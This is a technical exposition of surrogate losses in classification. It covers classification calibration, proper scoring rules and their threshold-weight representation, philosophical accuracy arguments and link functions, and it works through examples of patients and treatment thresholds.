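If φ has a kink at 0, let its slope be a just to the left and b just to the right, where a < b because φ is convex. As v moves right from 0, φ(v) changes at the rate b and φ(−v) at the rate −a, so the conditional risk changes at the rate ηb − (1 − η)a. As v moves left from 0, the risk changes at the rate (1 − η)b − ηa. At η = 1/2, both rates equal (b − a)/2, which is positive. Both rates are continuous in η, so they stay positive for η in an interval around 1/2. For these η, the risk rises in both directions from 0, so the best score is exactly 0.

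Whether a convex margin loss is classification-calibrated depends only on its slope at 0. The hinge loss has a corner at v = 1, but it is calibrated because near 0 it is a straight line with slope −1. Moving the corner to 0 gives the perceptron loss, max(0, −v), whose slope is −1 to the left of 0 and 0 to the right. A score of 0 then has zero loss for either label, so it is optimal for every η, and minimizing the loss does not guarantee the correct label.

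### The best score for each probability

The five most common margin losses all pass the slope test, and for each of them Zhang lists the best score and the minimum conditional risk. Finding them takes one step of calculus. For the exponential loss, the slope of the conditional risk is −ηe^(−v) + (1 − η)e^v. It is zero when e^(2v) = η/(1 − η), which gives v = ½ log(η/(1 − η)). The table also gives the numerical values for two groups of patients, of whom 60% and 90% are ill (with natural logarithms):

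| Loss | φ(v) | Best score | H(η) | Best score and H at η = 0.6 | Best score and H at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − v)² | 2η − 1 | 4η(1 − η) | 0.20; 0.96 | 0.80; 0.36 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − v)² | 2η − 1 | 4η(1 − η) | 0.20; 0.96 | 0.80; 0.36 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | +1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) | 1.00; 0.80 | 1.00; 0.20 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 0.20; 0.98 | 1.10; 0.60 |
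| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−v)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) | 0.41; 0.67 | 2.20; 0.33 |

All the scores are positive, so both groups get the label "ill" under every loss in the table. With the hinge loss, both groups get the same score, so it can't be used to tell 60% from 90%. With the other four losses, the score rises whenever η does, so a formula can convert it back into a probability.

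The optimal score is not always unique or finite. At η = 1/2, every score between −1 and 1 is optimal for the hinge loss. For patients who are certainly ill, any score of 1 or more is optimal for both the hinge and the squared hinge, while the exponential and logistic losses keep decreasing as the score goes to infinity.

The H curves are familiar from proper losses. H is 4η(1 − η) for the squared losses, the entropy for the logistic loss, the curve of boosting loss for the exponential loss, and twice the tent-shaped curve of zero-one loss for the hinge loss. Because the losses are convex, the gap is φ(0) − H(η). At η = 0.6 it is 0.20 for the hinge loss, 0.04 for the squared losses and about 0.02 for the exponential and logistic losses. All five losses are calibrated, but predicting the wrong label for this group raises the hinge loss by far more than the others, which affects how strong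 a guarantee each loss gives.

### Losses that look right and fail

The slope test checks the loss at a single point, and Bartlett and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on that point. Let φ(v) be e^(−2v) when v is zero or negative and e^(−v) when v is positive. This loss is strictly convex, always decreasing, and steeper for wrong predictions than for right ones. Someone designing a loss by its shape might well prefer it to the plain exponential.

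The loss's slope at 0 jumps from −2 to −1. By the rates above, the conditional risk rises to the right of 0 when 2 − 3η is positive and to the left when 3η − 1 is positive. The best score is therefore 0 for every η between 1/3 and 2/3. Patients with a 60% chance of illness and patients with a 40% chance both get this score. Labeling a score of 0 "healthy" is wrong for about six in ten of the first group, and labeling it "ill" is wrong for about six in ten of the second. More data would not help, because 0 is the exact minimizer for the whole population. Outside this range the loss works properly, and patients with a 90% chance of illness get a score of about 0.50.

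A smaller kink does less damage. If the two slopes are −1.01 and −1, only values of η between about 0.4975 and 0.5025 get a score of 0, and a wrong label there has a regret of at most 0.005. The loss still fails the definition, because minimizing it doesn't guarantee the minimum error rate on every population. Rounding off the large kink over a tiny interval makes the loss differentiable and so calibrated, but then the best score at η = 0.6, though positive, is tiny, and so is the gap. Classification calibration is a yes-or-no property, so a calibrated loss can still be nearly useless for cases near the boundary.

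Another sign that a loss is not calibrated is that one score is optimal for two probabilities that require different labels, as with the kinked exponential. Indirect elicitation is the requirement that this never happens. In *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025) note that checking calibration directly can be laborious, and prove that under mild conditions indirect elicitation is equivalent to calibration for convex, differentiable losses on a single score. The equivalence does not hold with several scores.

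### Losses that look wrong and pass

The squared margin loss (1 − v)² has its minimum at v = 1 and rises on both sides. For an ill patient, the loss is 4 at both a score of 3, which gives the right prediction, and a score of −1, which gives the wrong one. The loss is still classification-calibrated because it is convex and its slope at 0 is negative (−2). The expected loss is smallest at a score of 2η − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a model that reaches this minimum is never penalized for correct scores beyond that range.

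Lin points out that the penalty can be far more severe. Suppose the loss is (1 − v)² up to v = 1 and 100(v − 1)² beyond it. For an ill patient, a score of 2 now gives a loss of 100, while a score of −2 gives a loss of only 9. The best scores are still 2η − 1, and the loss is still calibrated. The penalty can matter in practice because a model that is too simple to give each patient the best score may overshoot for the clearest cases, and fitting it to reduce the loss there may then distort its other predictions. Lin cites a remark by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani that squared loss usually performs quite well in boosting but is generally inferior to losses that keep decreasing as v increases.

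The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(kv) for some positive k, is not convex. It is an S-shaped curve that falls from 2 to 0, a smoothed version of the step in zero-one loss. Its conditional risk is

C(η, v) = 1 − (2η − 1) tanh(kv)

For the 70% group this is 1 − 0.4 tanh(kv), which decreases towards 0.6 as v grows but never reaches it, so no finite score is best. Scores on the wrong side have a risk of at least 1, so the gap between the lowest risk on that side and the 0.6 limit is 0.4. In general the gap is |2η − 1|, the same as for the hinge loss, and the sigmoid loss is therefore calibrated. Calibration guarantees a good classifier if training gets close to the lowest possible loss. But the sigmoid loss is not convex, so training may stop at a local minimum, which calibration does not prevent.

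A negative slope at 0 does not guarantee that a nonconvex loss is classification-calibrated. The loss 1 − sin v has a slope of −1 there, and its conditional risk has the same form as that of the sigmoid, with sin v in place of tanh(kv). For the 70% group, the risk reaches its minimum of 0.6 at v ≈ 1.57, but also at v ≈ −4.71, where the predicted label is wrong. A nonconvex loss can also be calibrated without being differentiable at 0. Zero-one loss is one example, and Lin mentions another, which is 2 for negative scores, falls from 1 to 0 between v = 0 and v = 1, and stays at 0 after that.

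*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a newer test that covers many convex and nonconvex losses. It applies to margin losses that are continuous, never increase, and tend to zero for large scores. Such a loss is consistent exactly when H(η) is below φ(0) for every η other than one half. If H(η) equals φ(0), then 0 is an optimal score, and it is on the wrong side. If H(η) is lower, any optimal score v must make either φ(v) or φ(−v) smaller than φ(0). Because φ never increases, the smaller value is the one with the positive argument, and the risk is lowest when the more likely label gets that value.

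The kinked exponential and the sigmoid loss both have φ(0) = 1. The kinked exponential fails the criterion because H = 1 at η = 0.6. The sigmoid passes because H = 2 min(η, 1 − η), which is below 1 except at η = 1/2. Frank found no earlier statement of the criterion.

### When the target is not the error rate

Classification calibration is defined relative to zero-one loss. When the two kinds of error have different costs, the boundary moves from one half to the threshold c, and the test has to move with it. Let L₊(v) be the loss for a positive case and L₋(v) the loss for a negative one, both convex and differentiable at 0. Song and colleagues give the condition, which they credit to a 2012 paper by Scott: L₊ must be falling at 0, L₋ must be rising, and

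c L₊′(0) + (1 − c) L₋′(0) = 0

The left side is the slope of the conditional risk at v = 0 when η = c. If this slope is zero, the best score changes sign at η = c.

Steinwart shows that a hinge loss with different weights for the two labels is not admissible, and warns that people sometimes recommend such losses for unbalanced data. The weights do make sense when they satisfy the condition above. For the doctor who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1, and weights of 0.9 for ill patients and 0.1 for healthy ones satisfy it. If a patient has a 20% chance of illness, the conditional risk for a score v between −1 and 1 is 0.26 − 0.10v, so the best score is 1 and the label is "ill". That is the right decision for this doctor, but someone who only wants to minimize the number of errors would label the patient "healthy".

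Song and colleagues study an objective that trades accuracy against differences in treatment between demographic groups, using one surrogate for each part. They find that consistency depends on each surrogate and on how the two interact.

Calibration can also fail to carry over when an adversary can alter the features. Suppose a prediction counts as wrong if moving the features by at most ε can produce the wrong label. Frank describes a population in which both labels are equally likely and the features are spread evenly over a ball of radius ε. A classifier that gives every case the same label is wrong half the time, which is the best possible. Another classifier has a score of 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where its score is −1/n. The adversary can move any case to the centre or away from it, and so make every prediction wrong. Yet as n grows, the worst-case surrogate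 loss approaches φ(0), which for a convex loss is the minimum on this population.

No convex loss is therefore consistent for every population against such an adversary, a result that Frank credits to Meunier and colleagues (2022). A loss is consistent if and only if H(1/2) is strictly below φ(0), and no convex loss meets this condition because the average of φ(v) and φ(−v) is never less than φ(0). A sigmoid shifted to the right, 1/(1 + e^(v − τ)) with a positive τ, meets it. Frank's earlier work suggests that convex losses rarely fail in this way in practice. When the features have a probability density, they fail only if the best classifier against the adversary is not essentially unique.

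## One threshold or all thresholds: how the two properties are related

The same doctor, for whom a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, might see a patient with a 20% chance of illness. If treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, then treating this patient does 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of harm on average and not treating does 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the doctor should treat. But a classifier with its boundary at one half labels this patient "healthy", and a doctor who acts on that label does more than twice as much harm on average as necessary.

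The doctor can't tell from the label alone whom to treat, because a patient with a 2% chance of illness gets the same label and is better left untreated (an expected harm of 0.18, against 0.98 with treatment). A classifier with its boundary at 0.1 would solve the problem until the relative harm of the two errors changed. If a missed case were only three times as bad as a false alarm, the boundary would be 0.25, and the doctor should leave the 20% patient untreated, for an expected harm of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The probability, 0.2, leads to the right decision in both situations.

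### Calibration at a threshold c

Reid and Williamson extend classification calibration from one half to any threshold c, and state it for losses on probabilities. A loss is calibrated at c if, for every η other than c,

lowest L(η, q) over all reports q on the wrong side of c > H(η)

The wrong side is every report at or above c when η is below c, and every report at or below c when η is above c. A report of exactly c therefore always counts as wrong, just as a score of 0 did for margin losses.

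Absolute loss is calibrated at one half but not at 0.1. For the 70% group, its conditional risk is 0.3 at the best report, q = 1, and at least 0.5 for any report of one half or less. For the patient with a 20% chance of illness, the risk is 0.2 + 0.6q, so the best report is 0, and a doctor who compares that report with 0.1 will not treat, even though 0.2 is above that threshold. Under squared loss, the same patient's risk is 0.16 + (q − 0.2)², and every report of 0.1 or less is at least 0.01 above the minimum.

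The earlier argument for whole populations also applies to cost-weighted error at c, where the regret of a wrong label is |η − c| instead of |2η − 1|. So if a loss is calibrated at c and its expected value approaches the minimum, the cost-weighted error of the resulting labels also approaches its minimum.

### Calibrated everywhere means strictly proper

Reid and Williamson prove that a loss on probabilities is calibrated at every c between 0 and 1 exactly when it is strictly proper.

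If a loss is calibrated at every threshold, then for the patient with η = 0.2, every report other than 0.2 has a risk above the minimum, H(0.2). This is because some threshold always fits between two different numbers, which puts the other report on the wrong side of it. A report of 0.3, for example, is on the wrong side of the threshold 0.25. If the loss is also continuous, a report of 0.2 attains the minimum, because reports whose risk approaches the minimum must converge to 0.2.

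Reid and Williamson don't mention continuity, but the theorem needs it or a similar condition. Suppose we add a penalty of 1 to squared loss whenever the report is exactly 0.7, whatever the outcome. The loss is still calibrated at every threshold, because reports close to 0.7 are unaffected. But the 70% group no longer has a best report, because 0.7 incurs the penalty and any other report can be improved by moving closer to 0.7.

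The converse needs a further step, because strict properness only makes each false report worse than the truth, whereas calibration requires a single positive gap in risk between the truth and a whole range of reports. Suppose η is below c. Under a proper loss, the risk never falls as the report moves away from η, so every report from c upwards has at least the risk of reporting c, which is greater than H(η) by strict properness.

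The slope formula showed this for smooth losses. For any other proper loss, take two reports a and b with η < a < b, and let the true probability t vary. The difference L(t, b) − L(t, a) is linear in t. It is nonnegative at t = a, where a is the truthful report, and nonpositive at t = b, where b is. The line therefore cannot slope upwards, so the difference is also nonnegative at t = η, which lies to the left of a. This means that the nearer report a has a risk no higher than that of b. The lowest risk on the wrong side of c therefore occurs at c itself. Strict properness puts that risk above H(η), and the gap is the regret of reporting c.

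(The printed proof takes a different route. It ends with the claim that H(η) lies strictly below the lowest risk of all reports other than η, taken together. That is false for squared loss, where reports of 0.21, 0.201 and so on bring the risk as close to H(0.2) as one likes. The theorem only needs each of them, separately, to be worse than the truth.)

Minimizing a strictly proper loss over a whole population therefore also gives the right label at every threshold, including one half. The theorem also implies that any continuous loss that serves all doctors, whatever relative weight they give to false positives and false negatives, has η as its only best report, so such a loss cannot avoid estimating probabilities. Conversely, the correct labels at enough different thresholds determine η to any desired precision.

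### A proper loss as a sum of errors

The theorem suggests that a strictly proper loss somehow checks every threshold. For smooth losses, the slope condition shows how. In terms of the weight function w, it gives the slopes ℓ₀′(q) = q w(q) and ℓ₁′(q) = −(1 − q) w(q). If a perfect forecast has a loss of zero, adding up these slopes gives

ℓ₀(q) = ∫ c w(c) dc, over thresholds c from 0 to q

ℓ₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over thresholds c from q to 1

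Suppose many doctors receive the same report q, and each treats the patient if q exceeds their own threshold c. Let w(c) be the density of doctors with threshold c. Each loses c by treating a healthy patient and 1 − c by failing to treat an ill one. If the patient is healthy, the doctors with thresholds below q make a mistake, and the first integral is their total loss. If the patient is ill, the doctors with thresholds above q make a mistake, and the second integral is their total loss. A proper loss is therefore a sum of cost-weighted errors.

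For squared loss, w is 2 at every threshold. If the report is 0.7 and the patient turns out to be healthy, each doctor with a threshold c between 0 and 0.7 loses 2c. These losses integrate to 0.7² = 0.49, which is the squared loss of the report.

Regret has an equally simple form. A doctor acts differently on q than on η only if their threshold lies between the two, and that mistake has a regret of |η − c|. So

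L(η, q) − H(η) = ∫ |η − c| w(c) dc, over thresholds c between η and q

If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.9 misleads only doctors with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. With w = 2, their regrets add up to 0.04, as before.

Conversely, any mixture of cost-weighted errors with non-negative weights is a proper loss, because each error is lowest on average when the report is η. Buja and colleagues describe the proper losses as a cone, since adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. The cost-weighted errors are the extreme elements of the cone, and every other proper loss is a mixture of them.

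Buja and colleagues trace the representation to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971). They credit its most general form to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). That form also covers losses with jumps, for which w includes lumps of weight at single thresholds. The H curve of a single cost-weighted error is a tent with its peak at c, and the H curve of a proper loss is a sum of such tents. H therefore has a kink where there is a lump of weight, bends smoothly where weight is spread over a range, and is straight where there is no weight.

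The four standard losses have these weights:

| Loss | w(c) | At c = 0.5 | At c = 0.1 | At c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | a lump of 2 at one half | all of it | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Boosting | 1/(2(c(1 − c))^(3/2)) | 4 | 19 | 508 |

The lump for zero-one loss is 2 because cost-weighted error at one half charges only ½ for each mistake. (Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its weights too and makes no difference to the best report, so published tables vary by such factors.)

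Only the relative weights matter when comparing losses. A threshold of 0.01 counts as much as a threshold of 0.5 under squared loss, 25 times as much under log loss and 127 times as much under boosting loss. The heavy weight on thresholds near zero explains why log loss can be infinite. If a forecaster gives an ill patient a probability of 0, the doctors at every threshold make a mistake, and so many of them have thresholds near zero that their losses have no finite sum.

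Buja and colleagues place all four losses in one family, with weights proportional to (c(1 − c))^(α − 1). Boosting loss has α = −½, log loss has α = 0 and squared loss has α = 1. As α grows, the weight concentrates around one half, and with suitable scaling the loss approaches zero-one loss. A modeller can use an asymmetric version of the family to choose w to suit a threshold other than one half.

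They also interpret 1/w as the variance that a loss implicitly assigns to an outcome with probability q. Log loss assigns q(1 − q), which is the actual variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Squared loss assigns the same variance to every outcome, so relative to other observations, it treats those with extreme probabilities as less precise than they are, while boosting loss treats them as more precise.

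### Where the weight has to be

Only half of Reid and Williamson's corollary about calibration is true. It states that a proper loss is calibrated at c if and only if w(c), the weight the loss gives to c, is not zero. This seems natural because a proper loss adds up errors over thresholds. The corollary is the same in their preprint and in the version that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2010.

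The weight function w(c) = (c − ½)² is zero at one half and positive everywhere else. With this weight, the slope of the conditional risk is (q − η)(q − ½)². For a patient with η = 0.6, the risk falls as q rises towards 0.6, except at q = ½, where its slope is zero. The only best report is still 0.6. The same reasoning applies to every η, so the loss is strictly proper. By the equivalence theorem, it is calibrated at every threshold, including one half, where w is zero.

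The gap can also be calculated directly. On the wrong side of one half, the risk is lowest at q = ½, where the regret is (η − ½)⁴/12. This is positive for every η except one half. The corollary is wrong because Reid and Williamson earlier treat calibration at c as equivalent to a nonzero slope of the risk at q = c, when the risk can have zero slope there and still decrease before and after that point.

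Because of the missing weight, the gap at η = 0.6 is only about 0.000008. Multiplying the loss by 24, which gives it the same total weight as squared loss, raises the gap to only 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for squared loss. A model trained on this loss would have to get extremely close to the minimum before the guarantee became useful for patients whose η is near one half.

What matters is the weight near c, on both sides. For η above c, the gap is

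∫ (η − t) w(t) dt, over thresholds t from c to η

For the extra risk to be positive for every η above c, the loss needs some weight in every interval just above c, however short. For η below c, it needs weight in every interval just below. Suppose squared loss had no weight between 0.4 and 0.5. A patient with η = 0.45 could then get a report of 0.5 at no extra risk, or 0.501 at almost none, so the loss would not be calibrated at one half despite all its weight above one half. Buja and colleagues give the same two-sided condition for η to be the only best report. A smooth proper loss is therefore calibrated at c exactly when c is the only best report for patients whose true probability is c.

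A point mass of weight at c itself causes a problem with ties. Reid and Williamson also state that cost-weighted error at a threshold c₀ is calibrated at c exactly when c₀ = c. In their definition of this loss, a report of exactly c leads to the positive label. That label is correct when η is above c, so a report of c then has the lowest possible risk. But their definition of calibration counts c as a report on the wrong side, so there is no gap between the lowest wrong-side risk and the lowest risk overall. Read literally, their definitions make the loss uncalibrated even at its own threshold.

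One could repair this with a small change, either by defining the wrong side as the set of reports that lead to the wrong label or by giving a report of exactly c the average of the two labels' losses. Either change makes the gap positive for every η other than c, so the statement holds. The choice makes no difference for continuous losses such as squared loss and log loss.

### Both properties, one or neither

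A loss can have either property without the other. "Calibrated" here means calibrated at one half:

| | Calibrated at one half | Not calibrated at one half |
|---|---|---|
| **Proper** | Squared loss, log loss | Cost-weighted error at c = 0.1 |
| **Not proper** | Absolute loss | (y − q²)² |

Squared loss and log loss are strictly proper, so they are calibrated at every threshold, including one half. Absolute loss is calibrated only at one half, because its best report is 0 when η is below one half and 1 when η is above it.

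Cost-weighted error at 0.1 is proper because the truthful report always leads to the right treatment decision. But for the patient with a 20% chance of illness, reports of 0.2 and 0.9 both lead to treatment and have the same risk, 0.08. One report is below one half and the other is above it, so minimizing the loss does not guarantee a report on the correct side of one half. No strictly proper loss could appear in this cell of the table.

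The loss (y − q²)² is squared loss with q² in place of q, so the best report is q = √η. A patient with a 30% chance of illness gets a report of about 0.55, which is above the 0.5 threshold even though the true probability is below it. The same happens for every η between 0.25 and 0.5. The loss isn't calibrated at any other threshold c between 0 and 1 either, because every η between c² and c gets a report above c.

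Although (y − q²)² has neither property, it loses less information than absolute loss. Anyone who knows which loss was used can square the best report to recover η exactly. No formula can recover η under absolute loss, because the best report is the same for every patient whose η is above one half. Both properties, as defined so far, depend on reading the report as a probability, without converting it first.

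### The value of a belief when the decision is unknown

The sum over thresholds also gives philosophers a practical reason to measure the accuracy of credences with a strictly proper loss. In *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2008), Allan Gibbard doubted that caring about truth alone requires such a loss and looked to the value of credences as guides to action.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, develops this approach with Schervish's theorem. In one example, Alice has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Her decision depends only on the extra loss from making the wrong choice, which is 2 if she takes the umbrella and it stays dry, and 3 if she leaves it and it rains. She should therefore take the umbrella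 if her credence in rain is above 2/5. Her extra loss is 5 times the cost-weighted error with c = 2/5.

Any choice between two options that depends on one uncertain event reduces in this way to a threshold and a stake. People often don't yet know which choices they will face, but Alice can still average over the possible decisions to work out how much she expects to lose by acting on a given credence. Each threshold gets a weight equal to the probability density of facing it times the expected stakes. By Schervish's theorem, the result is a proper loss, and it is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold.

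Squared loss exactly matches the average loss from one kind of bet. Suppose someone offers Alice a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. If her credence in rain is q, she buys the ticket when its price is below 2q. She then loses q² dollars on average if it stays dry, and if it rains, she misses out on an average of (1 − q)² dollars in profit by turning down the ticket at higher prices.

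Log loss suits decisions with high stakes at thresholds near 0 and 1. In Levinstein's example of a house fire, credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 lead to very different choices about insurance. The match is imperfect because log loss gives ever more weight to thresholds as they approach 0, even though credences of one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same choices. For rain, Levinstein prefers the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, which gives the most weight to thresholds near one half.

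The weights also affect which evidence is worth having. Suppose Alice thinks her team has a 50% chance of having won. She can find out who pitched, which will move her credence to 75% or 25%, or ask a friend who has a 20% chance of knowing the result. Her expected squared loss would be lower after learning the pitcher (0.1875) than after asking the friend (0.2), but her expected log loss would be slightly higher (about 0.56 versus 0.55). Someone who expects decisions at all thresholds equally often should look up the pitcher, and someone who expects mostly extreme thresholds should ask the friend.

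Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* contains a similar argument. In its example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. Raising both to 0.5 would make the credences coherent and protect Joshua from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. It would also lower the total squared loss from 0.68 to 0.5, however the coin lands.

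Joshua now has to choose between F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and G, which pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. G is better for anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3. With a credence of 0.2, Joshua chooses G, which is worth 4.6 on average, but with a credence of 0.5 he chooses F, which is worth only 3.8. Other bets have other thresholds, and only a credence of 0.2 in heads leads to the better choice for all of them. Konek concludes that immunity to guaranteed losses is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, and that strictly proper losses are a better one.

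How much this shows about accuracy is disputed. On Levinstein's account, two people with the same credences about the same facts can differ in accuracy because they expect to face different decisions. Whether a score is strictly proper also depends on those expectations. If Alice were certain that she would never face a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, she would have no reason to prefer one credence in that range to another, even though one of them would surely be closer to the truth. Levinstein accepts that the account will not satisfy people who want a purely epistemic notion of accuracy.

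The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two purely epistemic alternatives. Leitgeb and Pettigrew give one set of conditions on accuracy measures, and D'Agostino and Sinigaglia give another. Both sets single out the Brier score. If either set is right, accuracy gives every threshold equal weight, whatever decisions a person expects to face.

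Levinstein's practical account also assumes that Alice's credences obey the axioms of probability and that she maximizes expected utility, so it can't be used to derive those axioms from accuracy. It leaves out beliefs that people value for their own sake, such as the belief that their colleagues are fond of them, and beliefs that change the chance of the event they are about. Its weights depend on how finely Alice divides up the possibilities. If she would leave the umbrella at home in light rain, taking it is a bet on heavy rain rather than on rain in general. Levinstein has no general solution but leans towards the finest division that the person can manage.

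In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) tries to do without utilities altogether. Horowitz reports that Gibbard and Maher both objected, in different ways, that the usual theory assigns value to much more than accuracy. Horowitz instead proposes that credences are accurate to the extent that they license true guesses. A person who must choose between two propositions, aiming only to choose a true one, may guess whichever has the higher credence. The guess counts for or against their accuracy only if exactly one of the two propositions is true.

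A threshold can arise even without practical costs such as treatment or money. Suppose someone must choose between "this patient is ill" and "a random number from 1 to 100 will be 10 or less", and a false guess counts only if the other statement is true. They should guess "ill" if their credence in illness is above 0.1. If the patient is healthy, a guess of "ill" counts as an error with probability 0.1, the chance that the number is 10 or less. If the patient is ill, a guess in favour of the number counts as an error with probability 0.9, the chance that the number is above 10. The probability of an error that counts is therefore the cost-weighted error at c = 0.1. Adding up similar questions at every other threshold would give a strictly proper loss, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each question gets.

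## Reading a probability from a score: link functions

Suppose a classifier gives a patient a score of 0.5. The score is positive, so the label is "ill", but the chance of illness it corresponds to depends on the loss used to train the classifier. If the fit is perfect, the chance is 62% under logistic loss, 73% under exponential loss and 75% under squared loss.

A link function ψ is an increasing, invertible map from probabilities to scores, and its inverse turns scores back into probabilities. A loss on scores is a proper composite loss if, for some link ψ, the score ψ(η) minimizes the conditional risk at every η. It is strictly proper composite if ψ(η) is the only minimizer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) gives this definition, with logistic loss as its example.

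### Finding the inverse link

For a differentiable margin loss, the link follows from the slope of the conditional risk, ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v). At the best score the slope is zero:

η φ′(v) = (1 − η) φ′(−v)

Earlier this equation gave the best score for a known η. Solved for η instead, it gives the probability for which a known score is best:

q(v) = φ′(−v) / (φ′(−v) + φ′(v))

A zero slope does not by itself guarantee a minimum. But if s(v) stands for −(φ′(v) + φ′(−v)), the slope of the risk at any score is

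s(v) (q(v) − η)

If s is positive and q(v) strictly increases with v, the risk falls until q(v) reaches η and rises afterwards. The loss is then strictly proper composite, and q is the inverse link.

For logistic loss, φ′(v) is −1/(1 + e^v), so the denominator is −1 and the formula reduces to the S-shaped logistic function. For exponential loss, φ′(v) is −e^(−v), and the formula gives the same curve with the score doubled. For squared loss, φ′(v) is −2(1 − v), and the formula gives a straight line.

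| Loss | Inverse link q(v) | Probability at v = 0.5 | Score at which q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−v)) | 0.62 | −2.20 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) | 0.73 | −1.10 |
| Squared | (1 + v)/2 | 0.75 | −0.80 |

The last column gives the score cut-off for the doctor's threshold of 0.1. Strictly proper losses are calibrated at every threshold, and so are strictly proper composite losses, provided the score cut-off for a threshold c is ψ(c). The doctor can therefore keep a classifier trained with any of these losses and move its boundary from zero to the score in that column.

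For squared loss, the line that converts scores to probabilities gives values above 1 for scores above 1, and values below 0 for scores below −1. A score of 1.4, for example, would mean a 120% chance of illness. Such scores never minimize the expected loss, but a model that fits imperfectly can produce them. The squared hinge loss gives the same line between −1 and 1, but the probability stays at 1 for higher scores and at 0 for lower ones.

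Some smooth losses have no link. For the sigmoid loss, φ′(v) and φ′(−v) are equal, so the formula gives one half for every score. The hinge loss has no usable link either, because the score that minimizes its expected value is the same for a 60% and a 90% chance of illness.

### The wrong link

You can't tell from a score alone which loss the model was trained with, so it is easy to apply the wrong formula. If a model trained with exponential loss fits perfectly, it gives patients with a 90% chance of illness a score of 1.10. Someone who assumes the logistic function works for any score will read this as 75%. The opposite mistake, reading a logistic-loss score of 2.20 with the exponential link, turns 90% into 99%.

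In general, the logistic reading of a perfect exponential-loss score is

√η / (√η + √(1 − η))

which is closer to one half than η is, except at 0, ½ and 1. More data would not correct it, because the scores are already right.

The mistake doesn't change labels assigned at a threshold of one half, since both links map a score of zero to a probability of one half, but it can change decisions at other thresholds. A patient with a 5% chance of illness gets a score of −1.47 under exponential loss, which the logistic function turns into 19%. The doctor with a threshold of 0.1 would then treat this patient, raising the expected harm from 0.45 to 0.95. Applying the correct formula to the same scores fixes the mistake without retraining the model.

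### Exponential loss on the probability scale

Substituting the link into a margin loss also gives the corresponding proper loss. For exponential loss, the link is v = ½ log(q/(1 − q)). Substituting it into e^(−v), the loss for an ill patient, gives √((1 − q)/q), the boosting loss introduced earlier. Buja and colleagues credit Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani with finding, in 2000, the link that turns boosting scores into probabilities, but note that they did not also move the loss itself to the probability scale. Substituting the matching link turns logistic loss into log loss, and the squared margin loss into four times the squared loss on probabilities. Changing the link relabels the reports but does not change H(η) or the regret of each report.

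The severity of exponential loss is easier to see on the probability scale. If a forecaster gives an ill patient a probability of 0.001 of being ill, log loss is 6.9 and boosting loss is 31.6. Buja and colleagues think boosting probably succeeds despite its loss function. They consider the loss harmless for classification with very flexible models, but no better than log loss for fitting linear models.

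### When is a composite loss convex?

The proper loss and the link can be chosen separately. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) treats the choice of proper loss as statistical and the choice of link as a matter of optimization. The proper loss determines how much each error counts, and the link affects whether the composite loss is convex in the score.

A smooth loss is convex when its slope never decreases. In terms of the weight function w, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −(1 − q)r(q) for an ill patient and q r(q) for a healthy one, where

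r(q) = w(q) / ψ′(q)

The composite loss is therefore convex if and only if, as q increases, q r(q) never falls and (1 − q) r(q) never rises.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to choose a link with ψ′ = w, so that r is 1 everywhere. This is the canonical link, which *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (2026) defines as −H′. The slope of the conditional risk is then simply q(v) − η, and the risk itself has the form

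A(v) − ηv

where A is a convex function whose slope is the inverse link. Every smooth, strictly proper loss therefore has at least one link that makes it convex. For log loss this is the logistic link, and for squared loss it is the straight line.

One can also start from the inverse link and derive the loss. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* gives the example of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which maps a score of 0.5 to a probability of 0.69. This function is the canonical inverse link of a proper loss other than log loss.

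Exponential loss is convex without using its canonical link, as Buja and colleagues point out. The canonical link for boosting loss is (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)), and it gives the margin loss

φ(v) = (√(v² + 4) − v)/2

For very negative scores, this loss grows in proportion to the size of the score, whereas e^(−v) grows exponentially. Both are the same proper loss with different links, so they penalize any given probability equally. The exponential growth is partly due to how the link maps scores to probabilities.

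With other links, a proper loss may not be convex in the score. Buja and colleagues suggest using a link such as the logistic one with squared loss, because a straight line can give estimates outside the range from 0 to 1. For an ill patient the loss is then (1 − q)², where q is the logistic function of the score. This loss falls from 1 to 0 as the score goes from minus to plus infinity, so it cannot be convex, because a bounded convex function on the whole line must be constant. It is concave wherever q is below 1/3.

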